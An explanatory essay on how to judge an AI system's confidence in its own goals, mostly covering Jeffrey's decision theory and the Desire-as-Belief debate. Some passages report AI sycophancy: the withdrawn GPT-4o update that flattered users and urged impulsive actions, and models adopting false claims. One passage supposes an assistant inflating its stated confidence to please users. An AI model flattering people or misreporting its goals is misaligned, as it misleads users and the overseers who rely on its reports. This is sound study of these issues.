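# Can an AI system be certain of its own goals, and how should its self-reports be scored?

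## What does it mean for an AI system to be certain of its goals?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Most people use one as an assistant, and some ask it what it is trying to do and how sure it is of that. It usually answers. How much to trust the answer is partly a question for decision theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how an agent's beliefs and desires should fit together when it makes choices, and partly a question for experiments that compare what models say about themselves with what they do.

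Suppose an assistant aims either at accurate answers or at the user's approval, and someone asks it which. Either goal would usually lead it to give users the same answers, since people tend to like correct ones. The answers differ when the user is wrong and would rather not hear it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a study of flattery and undue agreement in language models, includes a small example in which the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. An assistant that aims at accuracy answers 6, while one that aims at approval may well answer 5.

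Suppose also that the assistant's evidence about itself gives "accuracy" a probability of 0.8. For example, the assistant might start by considering both goals equally likely and then find a record of a conversation in which it corrected a mistaken user. If a system aiming at accuracy would do this in eight out of ten such conversations, and a system aiming at approval in two out of ten, Bayes' rule gives (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The numbers are invented, and real evidence about a system's goals would be much messier.

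### Credence, preference and desirability

Philosophers call a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, a credence. An assistant whose beliefs fit the evidence just described has a credence of 0.8 that it aims at accuracy and 0.2 that it aims at approval. Full belief, or certainty, is credence 1. The scale stops at 1 by convention, as the decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, and 0 to 100 would work as well. So a system is certain of its goal when it has credence 1 in a proposition (a claim that is either true or false) of the form "my goal is such-and-such".

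A credence need not be a feeling of conviction. The textbook argues that if it were, nobody could explain why the feeling should obey the rules of probability or guide choices. An older proposal measures credence by betting. If the most someone will pay for a bet that returns £1 if it rains is 80p, their credence in rain is 0.8. The textbook rejects this too, because people do not value money in strict proportion to its amount, and because buying a bet can change the odds of the thing it is about. For example, someone confident of buying no bets today should not pay close to £1 for a bet that they will buy none, since buying it would make them lose. Bets about goals have a further problem, which is that an observer has to know what the bettor wants to infer a credence from a bet, and the bettor's wants are what the observer is trying to find out. An assistant that aims at approval might bet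 whichever way it expects to please the person offering the bet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preference as a comparison between options. An agent prefers one option to another when the first is more desirable or choice-worthy for that agent, and is indifferent when the two are equally so. Many economists treat a preference as only a pattern of choice, while most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains the choices. The difference matters more for a machine than for a person, because researchers can record a machine's choices in bulk but have no agreed way to observe its judgements, if it makes any.

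Preferences also vary in strength, which decision theorists measure with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. This measures the strength of a preference only relative to other options, so it gives no absolute amount of wanting and cannot be used to compare one agent's wants with another's.

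The philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended this kind of measurement from prizes to propositions. For Jeffrey, the desirability of a proposition is how good the agent expects things to be if it is true. Two propositions are level when they are equally desirable, so that the agent is indifferent between them. *Desire Beyond Belief* summarises the Jeffrey-style view as saying that a rational agent assigns propositions both degrees of belief and degrees of desirability. "This assistant aims at accuracy" is a proposition, so the assistant can have a degree of belief in it and also rate its desirability.

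None of this requires the assistant to feel anything. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns against defining utility, the numerical measure of an agent's goals and desires, as pleasure or welfare, because an agent can coherently give up some of its own welfare to reduce the pain of others. The theory describes an idealised agent, though, and how closely any language model resembles one is an empirical question.

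### What a self-report is

A self-report is a system's own statement about its goals, preferences or inner states. For example, a system might say, "I aim at accuracy, and I am 95 per cent sure of it." Such reports are calibrated if the probabilities the system gives match how often its statements turn out to be true, so that 95 per cent of the statements it gives a probability of 0.95 are true. Calibration is measured over many statements, so a single answer can't show whether a system is calibrated. Scoring rules avoid this problem by grading each stated probability separately.

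*Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites earlier research finding that language models are partly calibrated about whether their own answers are correct. This is somewhat encouraging, but those tests use questions with an answer key. "What is your goal?" rarely has one, and the word "goal" is itself unclear.

### Four things called the goal

People use "the system's goal" for at least four things:

- the *intended objective*, which is what the designers wanted the system to do;
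- the *training signal*, which is what the training process in fact rewarded;
- the *behavioural goal*, which is what the system's choices tend to bring about across situations, or in other words the goal that best predicts those choices;
- the *stated goal*, which is the one the system names when someone asks.

The assistant that "aims at accuracy" has accuracy as its behavioural goal, and the plain word "goal" has that sense from here on.

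A failure at OpenAI shows how far these can differ. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the intended objective, a default personality that is useful, supportive and respectful of different values. The company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

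According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training then makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model "aimed to please the user", in OpenAI's words, by flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

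The company's account does not address the fourth sense, because it does not report what the updated model answered when asked about its purpose. The model could quite possibly have repeated the official description while its choices served a different goal, since training can teach the two separately.

The evidence does not fully support the simple explanation that a company rewarded approval and got an approval-seeking model. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often people chose the more agreeable of two model responses in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the chosen response was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, with the rest tied. In the Community Alignment dataset, the figures were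 15.8% and 14.3%, which is close to no preference. The gap was often widest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. There were exceptions, including a large one in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on responses. When users there made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. None of these datasets includes ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the study cannot rule out that this feedback rewarded flattery, but it suggests that "people reward flattery" is too simple as a general explanation.

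The behavioural goal is also harder to name than OpenAI's phrase suggests. If a model aims at the user's approval, its answers should depend on whether the user will see them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly and added a user's claim that a particular wrong option was right. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The false claim shifted answers towards the wrong option by about the same amount in both conditions.

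The models also deferred to sources other than the user, and did so more often when the source looked credible. On a set of questions where half the suggestions were corrections, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trusted source's 27%. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 78% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to assertions in the conversation, whoever makes them. So on factual quizzes, the goal that best predicts these models' choices may be neither accuracy nor approval. OpenAI's description of GPT-4o could still be right, because answering quizzes is very different from fuelling someone's anger. The example stipulates that its assistant has only two possible goals, but a real system may have others.

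Training can leave open which goal a system has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if, in every situation it contains, the best ways of acting for one are also the best for the other. An assistant's training would be ambiguous between accuracy and approval if it included no stubborn, mistaken users.

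To tell the two apart, researchers need cases where they conflict. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used scenes such as one in which a friend has baked a cake and the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars. The model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, "not amazing" being the sort of thing people choose for a bad cake. The researchers then assume that each phrase has a total value to the speaker of

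*w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression made*,

where the last term is how well the phrase conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wishes to project. They work backwards from many choices to the weights that best explain them.

When Murthy and colleagues told the models to make someone feel good, the weight on informativeness fell in all three model families they tested. Such instructions shifted the models more than they shift people. A goal inferred under one set of instructions may therefore fail to predict choices under another, which is why the definition includes the words "across situations". The researchers also acknowledge that their three terms come from studies of human speakers and might not be the best ones for describing a language model.

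Researchers can check a stated goal against behaviour in a similar way. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a questionnaire that included questions about their intentions on sycophancy, then a task modelled on Solomon Asch's experiments on social conformity. Stated intentions predicted behaviour moderately well within a single conversation, with a correlation of 0.47, but the correlation collapsed when the questionnaire and task took place in separate conversations. This suggests that the earlier answers, still in the model's context, helped produce the behaviour they appeared to predict.

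### Strength, confidence and stated confidence

Once it is clear which goal is meant, three questions about it remain, and the everyday phrase "being sure what one wants" does not distinguish between them.

A desirability scale can show how strongly an assistant prefers accuracy to approval. On this scale, an answer that is both accurate and welcome scores 1, and an answer that is neither scores 0. An assistant that places "accurate but unwelcome" at 0.55 and "wrong but welcome" at 0.45 slightly prefers accuracy, while one that places them at 0.95 and 0.05 strongly prefers it.

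The assistant's confidence that it has this preference is its credence in a proposition about itself, which is 0.8 in the example. This credence can vary independently of the preference's strength. The assistant with the narrow preference might have seen thousands of its own past choices and be almost certain which way it leans, while the one with the wide preference has seen hardly any and stays at 0.8. Some philosophers have tried to tie desire to belief. According to the Desire-as-Belief thesis, which *Desire Expectation Invariance* examines, the strength of a rational person's desire for something always matches her degree of belief that it is good. Even if that were true, it would connect desire to beliefs about what is good, not to beliefs about what one prefers.

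The confidence an AI system reports in its goals can differ from its actual credence. An assistant with a credence of 0.8 that its goal is accuracy might report 0.99 because training taught it to sound confident, or because users like to hear that their assistant is devoted to accuracy. In the second case, the inflated report would itself be a sign that the assistant aims at approval.

### Certainty and indifference

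Decision theorists have asked whether an agent must be indifferent among all the propositions it is certain of, meaning that it ranks them as equally desirable. Jeffrey's theory implies that it must. Someone certain both that today is Tuesday and that a sick friend has recovered would have to find the two equally desirable, though most people would say that the recovery is obviously better. The same implication covers an agent's certainty about its own goals. An AI assistant with a credence of 0.8 that it aims at accuracy can still regard this as good news, but at a credence of 1, if Jeffrey is right, it finds the proposition no more desirable than anything else it is certain of, such as that today is Tuesday.

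## Must everything an agent fully believes be equally desirable to it?

In Jeffrey's theory the answer is yes, because of how the theory calculates desirability. Most propositions can be true in more than one way. "My friend has recovered" is true if the friend is back to full strength, and also if the friend is up and about but tires easily. Philosophers call the most detailed ways things could be possible worlds, and each world settles every question that matters to the agent. The desirability of a proposition is the average value of the worlds in which it is true, with each world counting in proportion to its probability given that proposition:

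*V(A) = Σ V(w) × P(w | A)*

Here V(w) is the value of world w, P(w | A) is the agent's credence in w given A, and Σ is the sum over all worlds. Schwarz writes the formula this way in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, assuming for simplicity that there are finitely many worlds.

Suppose someone has a sick friend and has heard no news. They give credence 0.375 to a full recovery, which they value at 12, 0.125 to a partial recovery, which they value at 4, and 0.5 to the friend still being ill, which they value at −10. If the friend has recovered at all, a full recovery is three times as likely as a partial one, so the desirability of "my friend has recovered" is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10. The desirability of "my friend is still ill" is −10. A tautology is true in every world, so its desirability is the credence-weighted average over all of them, which is 0.375 × 12 + 0.125 × 4 + 0.5 ×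 (−10) = 0. This average is how good the person expects things to be overall.

### The proof

Now let the agent be certain of A, so that P(A) = 1. By definition, P(w | A) is P(w and A) divided by P(A). In a world where A is true, "w and A" amounts to w, so the ratio is P(w) divided by 1. In a world where A is false, P(w | A) is 0, and P(w) is 0 as well, because the agent has no credence left over for such worlds. So P(w | A) = P(w) for every world, and therefore

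*V(A) = Σ V(w) × P(w | A) = Σ V(w) × P(w) = V(T)*,

where T is the tautology. If the agent is also certain of B, the same steps give V(B) = V(T), so A and B are level.

In the example, a letter completely convinces the person that their friend has recovered. Their credences become 0.75 for a full recovery, 0.25 for a partial one and 0 for continued illness. The average over all worlds is now 10, which is also the desirability of "my friend has recovered". If they are certain that today is Tuesday, "today is Tuesday" also has a desirability of 10.

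Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reach the same result by dividing the tautology T into a proposition B and its negation, which gives V(T) = V(B) × P(B) + V(not-B) × P(not-B). As P(B) approaches 1, the second term shrinks towards 0 and V(B) approaches V(T). When P(B) is exactly 1, the world-by-world proof is a little safer, because Jeffrey's formula gives a desirability only to propositions with positive probability and so leaves V(not-B) undefined.

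The theorem implies only that propositions a person regards as settled are equally desirable to them. The person with the letter still values a full recovery at 12 and a partial one at 4, and can hope for a full one.

### The approach to certainty

By convention, Jeffrey sets the desirability of the tautology to zero, so a proposition has positive desirability if it is better than what the agent expects overall, and negative if it is worse. In the example, recovery is worth 10 on average and illness −10, so an agent with credence p in recovery expects 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Subtracting this from each value gives recovery a desirability of 20(1 − p) and illness −20p.

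| Credence in recovery | Desirability of recovery | Desirability of illness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10 | −10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | +4 | −16 | 20 |
| 0.99 | +0.2 | −19.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined | none |

An agent who is almost certain of something good has little to gain from hearing that it is true and a lot to lose if it is false. Bradley and Stefánsson give the example of surviving the day. Most people are nearly sure they will, so learning that they will would hardly excite them, but learning that they won't would be devastating.

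The difference in desirability between recovery and illness stays at 20 however confident the agent becomes, as long as illness remains possible. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007), a paper on how preferences should change when beliefs do, treats this as a general principle. Bradley imagines a lecturer who would much rather teach an advanced course in decision theory than an introductory course in logic. Hints about which course the head of department will assign should not change how much the lecturer prefers one to the other. On Bradley's account, when an agent's probabilities shift among a set of alternatives, the desirability of every alternative changes by the same amount. Good news lowers all the desirabilities by how much better the world has turned out than the agent expected, and bad news raises them. Between the second and third rows of the table, both desirabilities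 fall by 3.8.

Bradley uses this to answer a puzzle that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn and the mathematician Ethan Bolker put to Jeffrey. If an agent judges an action desirable, decides to do it and is sure it can, its credence that it will do the action should be 1. But then the action is only as desirable as the tautology, so the agent seems to be indifferent to what it has decided to do. If indifference removes the reason to act, anyone who makes a firm decision should immediately lose interest in carrying it out.

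Bradley replies that the puzzle confuses the agent's state of mind before deciding with its state afterwards. The agent never prefers the action to the tautology and fails to prefer it at the same time. As the agent becomes more confident that it will act, but is not yet certain, the action's desirability moves towards zero, the desirability of not acting becomes more negative, and the difference between them stays the same. At credence 1, no alternative is left to compare the action with. Jeffrey thought that this could not stop the agent because, as Bradley quotes him, the "indifference is predicated on the very fact that you are enacting A". I think this is right as a reply about action, but it also implies that once the matter is settled, the agent's present desirabilities no longer show why it chose as it did.

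### News, prices and Socrates

Leonard Savage suggested to Jeffrey one explanation for why certainty brings a proposition's desirability to zero. On this account, desirability measures news value, or how much the agent would welcome learning that the proposition is true. Nobody learns anything from hearing that it either rains or does not, so the tautology is neither good news nor bad. The same is true of anything else the agent is already certain of. The person who has read the letter, for example, would learn nothing from a second letter with the same message.

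Another explanation is based on what a person would give up to get something, which economists often use to measure how much the person wants it. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that someone unsure whether A is true might give up something of value to make it true, but would surely give up less, if anything, after learning that it is already true.

The figures in the table fit this reading exactly, if prices are in units of value. An agent with credence 0.99 in recovery expects 9.8 overall, on the original scale. If someone could guarantee the recovery, the agent would expect 10, so the guarantee is worth 0.2. At credence 1 the guarantee is worth nothing, because it would not improve what the agent already expects. The recovery itself may still be valuable to the agent, since the price measures only the improvement that a purchase would bring.

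The idea is much older than decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson trace it to Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that anyone who desires something "desires that which he has not already, and which is future and not present". If the objects of desire are propositions, this means that nobody desires what they already believe to be true. Jeffrey drew the same conclusion from his own theory.

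People do say they want things they already have, as a healthy person may say they want to be healthy. Socrates answers that such a person wants to stay healthy in the future. In Jeffrey's terms, "I am healthy today" and "I will be healthy next year" are different propositions, and someone can be certain of the first but not of the second. The person with the recovered friend would pay nothing to bring about the recovery, but might pay a lot to prevent a relapse.

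### Does learning that something is true change its desirability?

Philosophers disagree about whether a proposition's desirability should change when an agent learns that it is true. The assumption that it does not is known as Invariance. If V_A stands for the agent's desirabilities after learning A, Invariance is the equation

*V_A(A) = V(A)*.

The philosopher David Lewis relied on the assumption that learning A does not change A's desirability in his argument against the Desire-as-Belief thesis. Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues that this assumption is inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory, and Bradley and Stefánsson repeat the objection. Their reason follows from the proof above. After the agent learns A, A is as desirable as the tautology. If the tautology's desirability stays at zero, then A's desirability must have changed if A was good or bad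 news beforehand.

Schwarz objects that Invariance follows from Jeffrey's own formula. After the agent learns A, its credence in each world equals its earlier credence in that world given A. Conditioning on A again changes nothing, so the average desirability of the A-worlds stays the same, and V_A(A) = V(A). If both arguments were sound, every proposition with positive probability would have a desirability of zero, which is absurd.

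Schwarz traces the conflict to two assumptions that cannot generally both hold. The derivation of Invariance assumes that each world keeps its value when the agent learns something, while the argument against Invariance assumes that the tautology does. The tautology's value is the average value of the worlds, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is, so if the worlds keep their values, good or bad news changes it.

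Schwarz's example has two equally likely worlds, w₁ with a value of +1 and w₂ with a value of −1, so the tautology starts at 0. The agent learns that w₂ is the actual world. If the worlds keep their values, "w₂ is actual" stays at −1 and the tautology falls from 0 to −1. (Schwarz's text gives the preserved value as +1, which is a sign error.) If the tautology stays at 0 instead, "w₂ is actual" rises from −1 to 0. In both cases, the proposition and the tautology end up with the same value.

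Schwarz compares choosing between these scales to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. He credits the point to Jeffrey's *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977). He prefers to keep the worlds' values fixed, since changing scales in the middle of a calculation invites confusion, but he does not think either choice is the correct one.

Bradley and Stefánsson think there are better reasons for keeping the tautology fixed. The tautology is certain whatever else the agent learns, so its truth never makes a difference to anything, and a measure of the difference that a proposition makes should reflect this. Bradley's earlier paper adds an argument about when the desirability of one proposition is independent of another. He defines the desirability of X given Y as

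*V(X | Y) = V(X and Y) − V(Y) + V(T)*,

and calls X independent of Y if supposing Y makes no difference to the desirability of X. With this definition, independence runs in both directions, and only the tautology is independent of itself. The rival definition, which keeps the worlds' values fixed, equates V(X | Y) with V(X and Y). It makes every proposition independent of itself, and X can be independent of Y without Y being independent of X. Both results are odd if desirability is supposed to measure news value.

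Schwarz concludes that intuitions about particular cases can't decide between Bradley's definition of conditional desirability and its rival, because people have no clear enough notion of conditional desirability. In one example, two independent goods are worth $5 each and $10 together. Someone who supposes that they already have one should pay $5 for the other, as Bradley's definition implies. But if desirability is how happy the person would be to learn that a proposition is true, then once they suppose they have the first good, learning that they have the second would plausibly leave them as happy as having both would, which favours the rival definition.

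The two sides disagree less than the word "inconsistent" suggests. Bradley and Stefánsson say that Invariance fails because of where Jeffrey's scale puts its zero, and that the agent's ranking of worlds from better to worse need not change. They still have a case that their scale is the more natural measure of news value or willingness to pay. But moving the zero adds the same amount to every desirability, so propositions that are equally desirable on one scale are equally desirable on the other. On either scale, an agent certain of both the recovery and the day of the week finds them equally desirable.

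Whether certainty appears to remove desire depends on the choice of scale. On the scale that holds the tautology at zero, the recovery falls from 10 to 0 when the agent becomes certain of it. On the scale that holds the worlds' values fixed, the recovery stays at 10, while the tautology and "today is Tuesday" rise to 10. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that things lose their value once an agent is sure of them.

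### Savage's alternative

Someone who rejects the result could look for a theory that values outcomes separately from their probability, such as Savage's, the standard theory in economics. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, explains that Savage's theory distinguishes states, consequences and acts. States are features of the world outside the agent's control, consequences are what the agent cares about, and an act determines a consequence for each state.

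One of Bradley's examples is a choice between walking to an appointment and taking the bus. The bus arrives early in light traffic (utility 1) and very late in heavy traffic (utility −2). Walking means being a little late in either case (utility −1). If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the expected utility of the bus is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so the bus is better than walking. If the agent becomes certain that traffic is light, the expected utility of the bus rises to 1. The utility of arriving early remains 1, above that of arriving late, even when the agent is certain of arriving early.

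This is only an apparent counterexample to the claim that an agent must find everything it is certain of equally desirable, because the two theories rank different things. Savage's agent has preferences among acts, and through them among consequences, but not among the states it has beliefs about. To ask whether it prefers its friend's recovery to today's being Tuesday, we would first have to treat both as consequences that acts could produce.

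Savage's theory allows this, but *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay comparing the two frameworks, explains that the theory also requires an agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, however absurd. One of the essay's examples is an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it does not. An act that leads to the friend's recovery in every state would have to do so even in states where the friend has died. The essay quotes Bolker's objection that it is unreasonable to ask for preferences about events that the decision maker "feels cannot occur".

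Savage also requires that a consequence be equally valuable in every state. Bradley's example of the difficulty is health insurance. If the consequences of buying it are described as amounts of income, the same income may be worth more to someone in poor health, who has to pay for help, or less, if illness keeps them from enjoying it. To stop the value of a consequence from depending on the state, the agent would have to describe each consequence in great detail, including how much support friends, family and the state would provide. The theory also requires the states to be independent of the act, but an insured person may take less care of their health. Bradley argues that real decision makers can rarely meet all of these conditions at once.

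Jeffrey and Bolker drop Savage's division between acts, states and consequences. They treat all three as propositions, and the agent can have both credences in them and desires about them. As Bradley points out, rain is a state of the world to a farmer but a consequence to a shaman who performs rain dances. The agent can also have credences about its own actions, which Savage's framework keeps separate from its beliefs about the world. A theory of an agent's beliefs about itself needs something like this.

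The theories therefore disagree more about which possibilities an agent has to evaluate than about whether settled facts are equally good. Savage's agent can still prefer early arrival to late arrival after ruling out late arrival, because Savage's theory still requires it to evaluate late arrival, while Jeffrey's no longer does.

### Probability 1 and absolute certainty

The proof uses only credence 1, and an agent can have credence 1 in something without having ruled out every alternative. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, illustrates the difference with a fair coin tossed infinitely many times. The proportion of heads converges to one half with probability 1, but the coin could still land heads every time, and someone who gives convergence a probability of 1 may still consider this a serious possibility. For Levi, absolute certainty requires ruling out the alternatives.

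Jeffrey's formula makes no such distinction. Suppose that something terrible, but not infinitely bad, will happen if the proportion of heads fails to converge. The worlds where it fails to converge have a total probability of 0, so they add nothing to the average, and "the proportion converges" is exactly as desirable as the tautology. The agent may still consider the disaster possible and care about it, but the formula cannot assign the disaster a desirability, because that would require dividing by zero.

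Bolker's mathematical version of the theory closes the gap by ruling out such cases. It gives every proposition except a contradiction a positive probability, as the appendix to Bradley's 2007 paper sets out. Only the tautology can then have probability 1, because the negation of any other proposition with probability 1 would have probability 0 without being a contradiction. To represent an agent that has become certain of something else, we have to remove the possibilities the agent has ruled out. If the agent is certain that "my friend has recovered" and "today is Tuesday", both are true in every remaining case. The theory therefore treats them as the same proposition, the tautology, which makes them equally desirable.

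This is a strength of the theory only if an agent should have no attitudes to what it thinks cannot happen. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls this requirement austerity and counts it as an advantage. One commenter on the essay objects that events of probability 0 can occur when there are infinitely many possibilities. The constants of physics, for example, may take any of infinitely many values, each with probability 0, and they do take some value. Another commenter points out that Bolker's framework excludes such cases, but this does not show that an agent would be wrong to entertain them.

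The gap between credence 1 and a credence slightly below it matters more for most practical purposes. If an agent is 99 per cent sure of both the recovery and the day, and nothing it cares about depends on the day, it finds them almost equally desirable, at +0.2 and 0. But their negations are far apart, at −19.8 and 0. This agent's preferences therefore still contain all its priorities, though one would have to ask about bad news to find them.

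### Being glad and wanting

People who still rank the recovery above its being Tuesday are probably thinking of being glad rather than of wanting. Someone who knows an operation went well can be very glad that it did, but it would be strange for them to say they want it to have gone well. Being glad of something requires believing that it is so, while wanting it seems to require some doubt about whether it is so, or at least about whether it will last.

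Neither scale for desirability measures gladness. The recovery and "today is Tuesday" are both at 0 when the tautology is set at zero, and both at 10 when the worlds' values are fixed. Although the recovery keeps its value on the second scale, that value can't represent gladness, because "today is Tuesday" has the same one. To express that the person is glad of the recovery and unmoved by the day of the week, a theory has to compare each fact with some alternative to it.

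The person may be comparing the present with the time before the letter came, when the recovery had a desirability of 10 and its being Tuesday had a desirability of 0. But people are also glad of things they never doubted. For example, a parent who has always been certain that their child is healthy can still be glad of it.

A better comparison is with how things would have been otherwise. Bradley, following the philosopher James Joyce, distinguishes two ways of supposing something. One can suppose that it is in fact true, keeping as many current beliefs as possible, as when someone planning their finances supposes that they will be short of rent at the end of the month. Or one can suppose that it were true, contrary to fact. Someone who imagines that it had rained yesterday may have to give up the belief that they went for a walk, even if they did go and their feet are still sore from it.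 Jeffrey's desirabilities use only the first kind of supposition. If an agent is certain that its friend has recovered, it cannot suppose in this way that the friend is still ill, because it gives no credence to worlds where the friend is ill.

Joyce's causal decision theory uses the second kind. As Schwarz presents it, the theory replaces the probability of a world given A with the probability that the world would be actual if A were true, while leaving the worlds' values alone:

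*C(A) = Σ V(w) × P(w would be actual if A were true)*

For a fact of which the agent is certain, this again gives the same value as the tautology, since supposing what one already believes changes nothing. Counterfactual evaluation therefore does not overturn the result, but it does give the negation a value. Suppose the person with the letter thinks that their friend would still be ill without the recovery. The value would then be −10 instead of the 10 that the person now expects, a loss of 20. If today had been Wednesday, the friend would be just as well, so the loss would be 0. These differences are the same wherever one places the zero point of the value scale.

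Stefánsson and Schwarz disagree about Invariance here too. According to Schwarz, Stefánsson argues that someone who imagines, contrary to fact, that A is true imagines a situation in which they believe A, and that A is no better than the tautology relative to that situation. Schwarz replies that this again moves the zero point of the scale to the imagined situation. On a fixed scale, what one imagines can be better or worse than what one has, and being glad requires such a comparison.

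A defender of austerity might refuse to make the comparison, because the agent has ruled out the alternative. In the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a commenter defending the essay suggests that many statements about what might have been are really about the future. In the commenter's example, someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing, and sees after each choice what both rooms held. "I should have entered the other room" is useful to this person because the last pair of rooms may be a guide to the next. The commenter admits that not every counterfactual can be explained this way.

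Jeffrey's theory seems unable to fully explain being glad of a friend's recovery. Part of the gladness may be a wish that the illness does not return, which is about the future and so something the theory can handle. But the person would be glad even if nobody could catch the illness twice. To find out how much the recovery matters to someone who is certain of it, we have to ask what things would have been like without it. If an agent can't consider that question, its present preferences don't distinguish the recovery from a fact it is certain of but doesn't care about, such as the day of the week.

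## Is a strong preference the same as confidence about what one prefers?

How much someone cares about a friend's recovery seems different from how sure they are that they care that much. But some philosophers have thought that wanting something is a kind of belief, and on one version of this view the two are the same.

In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), Lewis imagines that your philosophy department is choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is an affable and fair-minded old friend. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that doing so would be good, all things considered, so a belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis agreed with David Hume that only desires move people to act, so he answers that you also have a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate. An opponent could reply that this cold desire is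 simply the belief that hiring the best candidate would be good.

Lewis turned the opponent's view into an equation, the Desire-as-Belief thesis, so that he could test it against decision theory. For every proposition A there is supposed to be another proposition, A° (pronounced "A-halo"), which is the proposition that A is good. A rational agent then desires A exactly as much as it believes A°:

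*V(A) = P(A°)*

Since credences run from 0 to 1, the thesis needs a scale of desirability that does so too.

If "good" means objectively good, the thesis has little to do with self-knowledge. But Bradley and Stefánsson point out that A° can equally mean that A satisfies the agent's desires. They think many people who believe value depends on desire would accept this version as a requirement of rationality.

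On this reading, the strength of an agent's preference is its confidence about what it prefers. If an assistant has a credence of 0.8 that correcting the user would satisfy its desires, it wants to correct the user to degree 0.8. Researchers could then learn how strongly the assistant wants to correct the user just by asking how sure it is that doing so would satisfy its desires.

### Lewis's argument

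Lewis gave the simplest version of his argument in a sequel from 1996, *Desire as belief II*. Suppose that an agent's desires always obey the thesis, including after it learns something. When it learns A, its credence in A° becomes P(A° | A), so its desire for A must take the same value. Lewis also assumes Invariance, on which learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Together, these assumptions give

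*P(A°) = V(A) = V_A(A) = P(A° | A)*.

So A and A° must be independent, which means learning A gives the agent no evidence about whether A is good. But ordinary learning can make two independent propositions dependent.

Suppose someone doesn't know whether they will get into a sold-out concert or whether they would like it, and considers the four combinations equally likely. A friend who has seen the guest list and the programme says, "If you don't get in, you'll miss a concert you'd have loved." This means "A or A°", and it rules out only the case where they miss a concert they wouldn't have liked. The table also shows what happens if the friend instead says, "You won't both get in and like it."

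| | Before | After "A or A°" | After "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets in, would like it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Gets in, wouldn't like it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Misses it, would like it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Misses it, wouldn't like it | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| *Credence in A°* | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| *Credence in A° given A* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Before the friend speaks, whether they get in is independent of whether the concert would satisfy them. After the first remark, their credence that it would satisfy them is 2/3, so the thesis sets their desire to get in at 2/3. If they then learn that they are in, that credence falls to 1/2. The thesis requires their desire to fall to 1/2 as well, but Invariance requires it to stay at 2/3. Lewis concludes that we must give up either the thesis or the usual rule for updating credences, and he gives up the thesis.

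The second remark comes from *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009), which uses it to make the same point. It leaves a wider gap between the two credences, which are 1/3 and 0. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit point out that shifts in credence can make desire and belief differ greatly, in either direction. They therefore think it would not help to weaken the thesis so that desire only roughly matches belief, or is proportional to it.

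*Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi, 1995) identifies two kinds of agent that escape the argument. An opinionated agent gives every proposition a credence of 0 or 1, so it has nothing left to learn and no news can break the independence. An indifferent agent finds every possibility equally good. For instance, an agent that is sure anything would satisfy it has credence 1 in A° for every A, and no remark about concerts will change that. In *Supposition and Choice*, Collins (1996) explains the proof as showing that, for any other agent, there is some proposition A for which a message like the friend's would break the independence.

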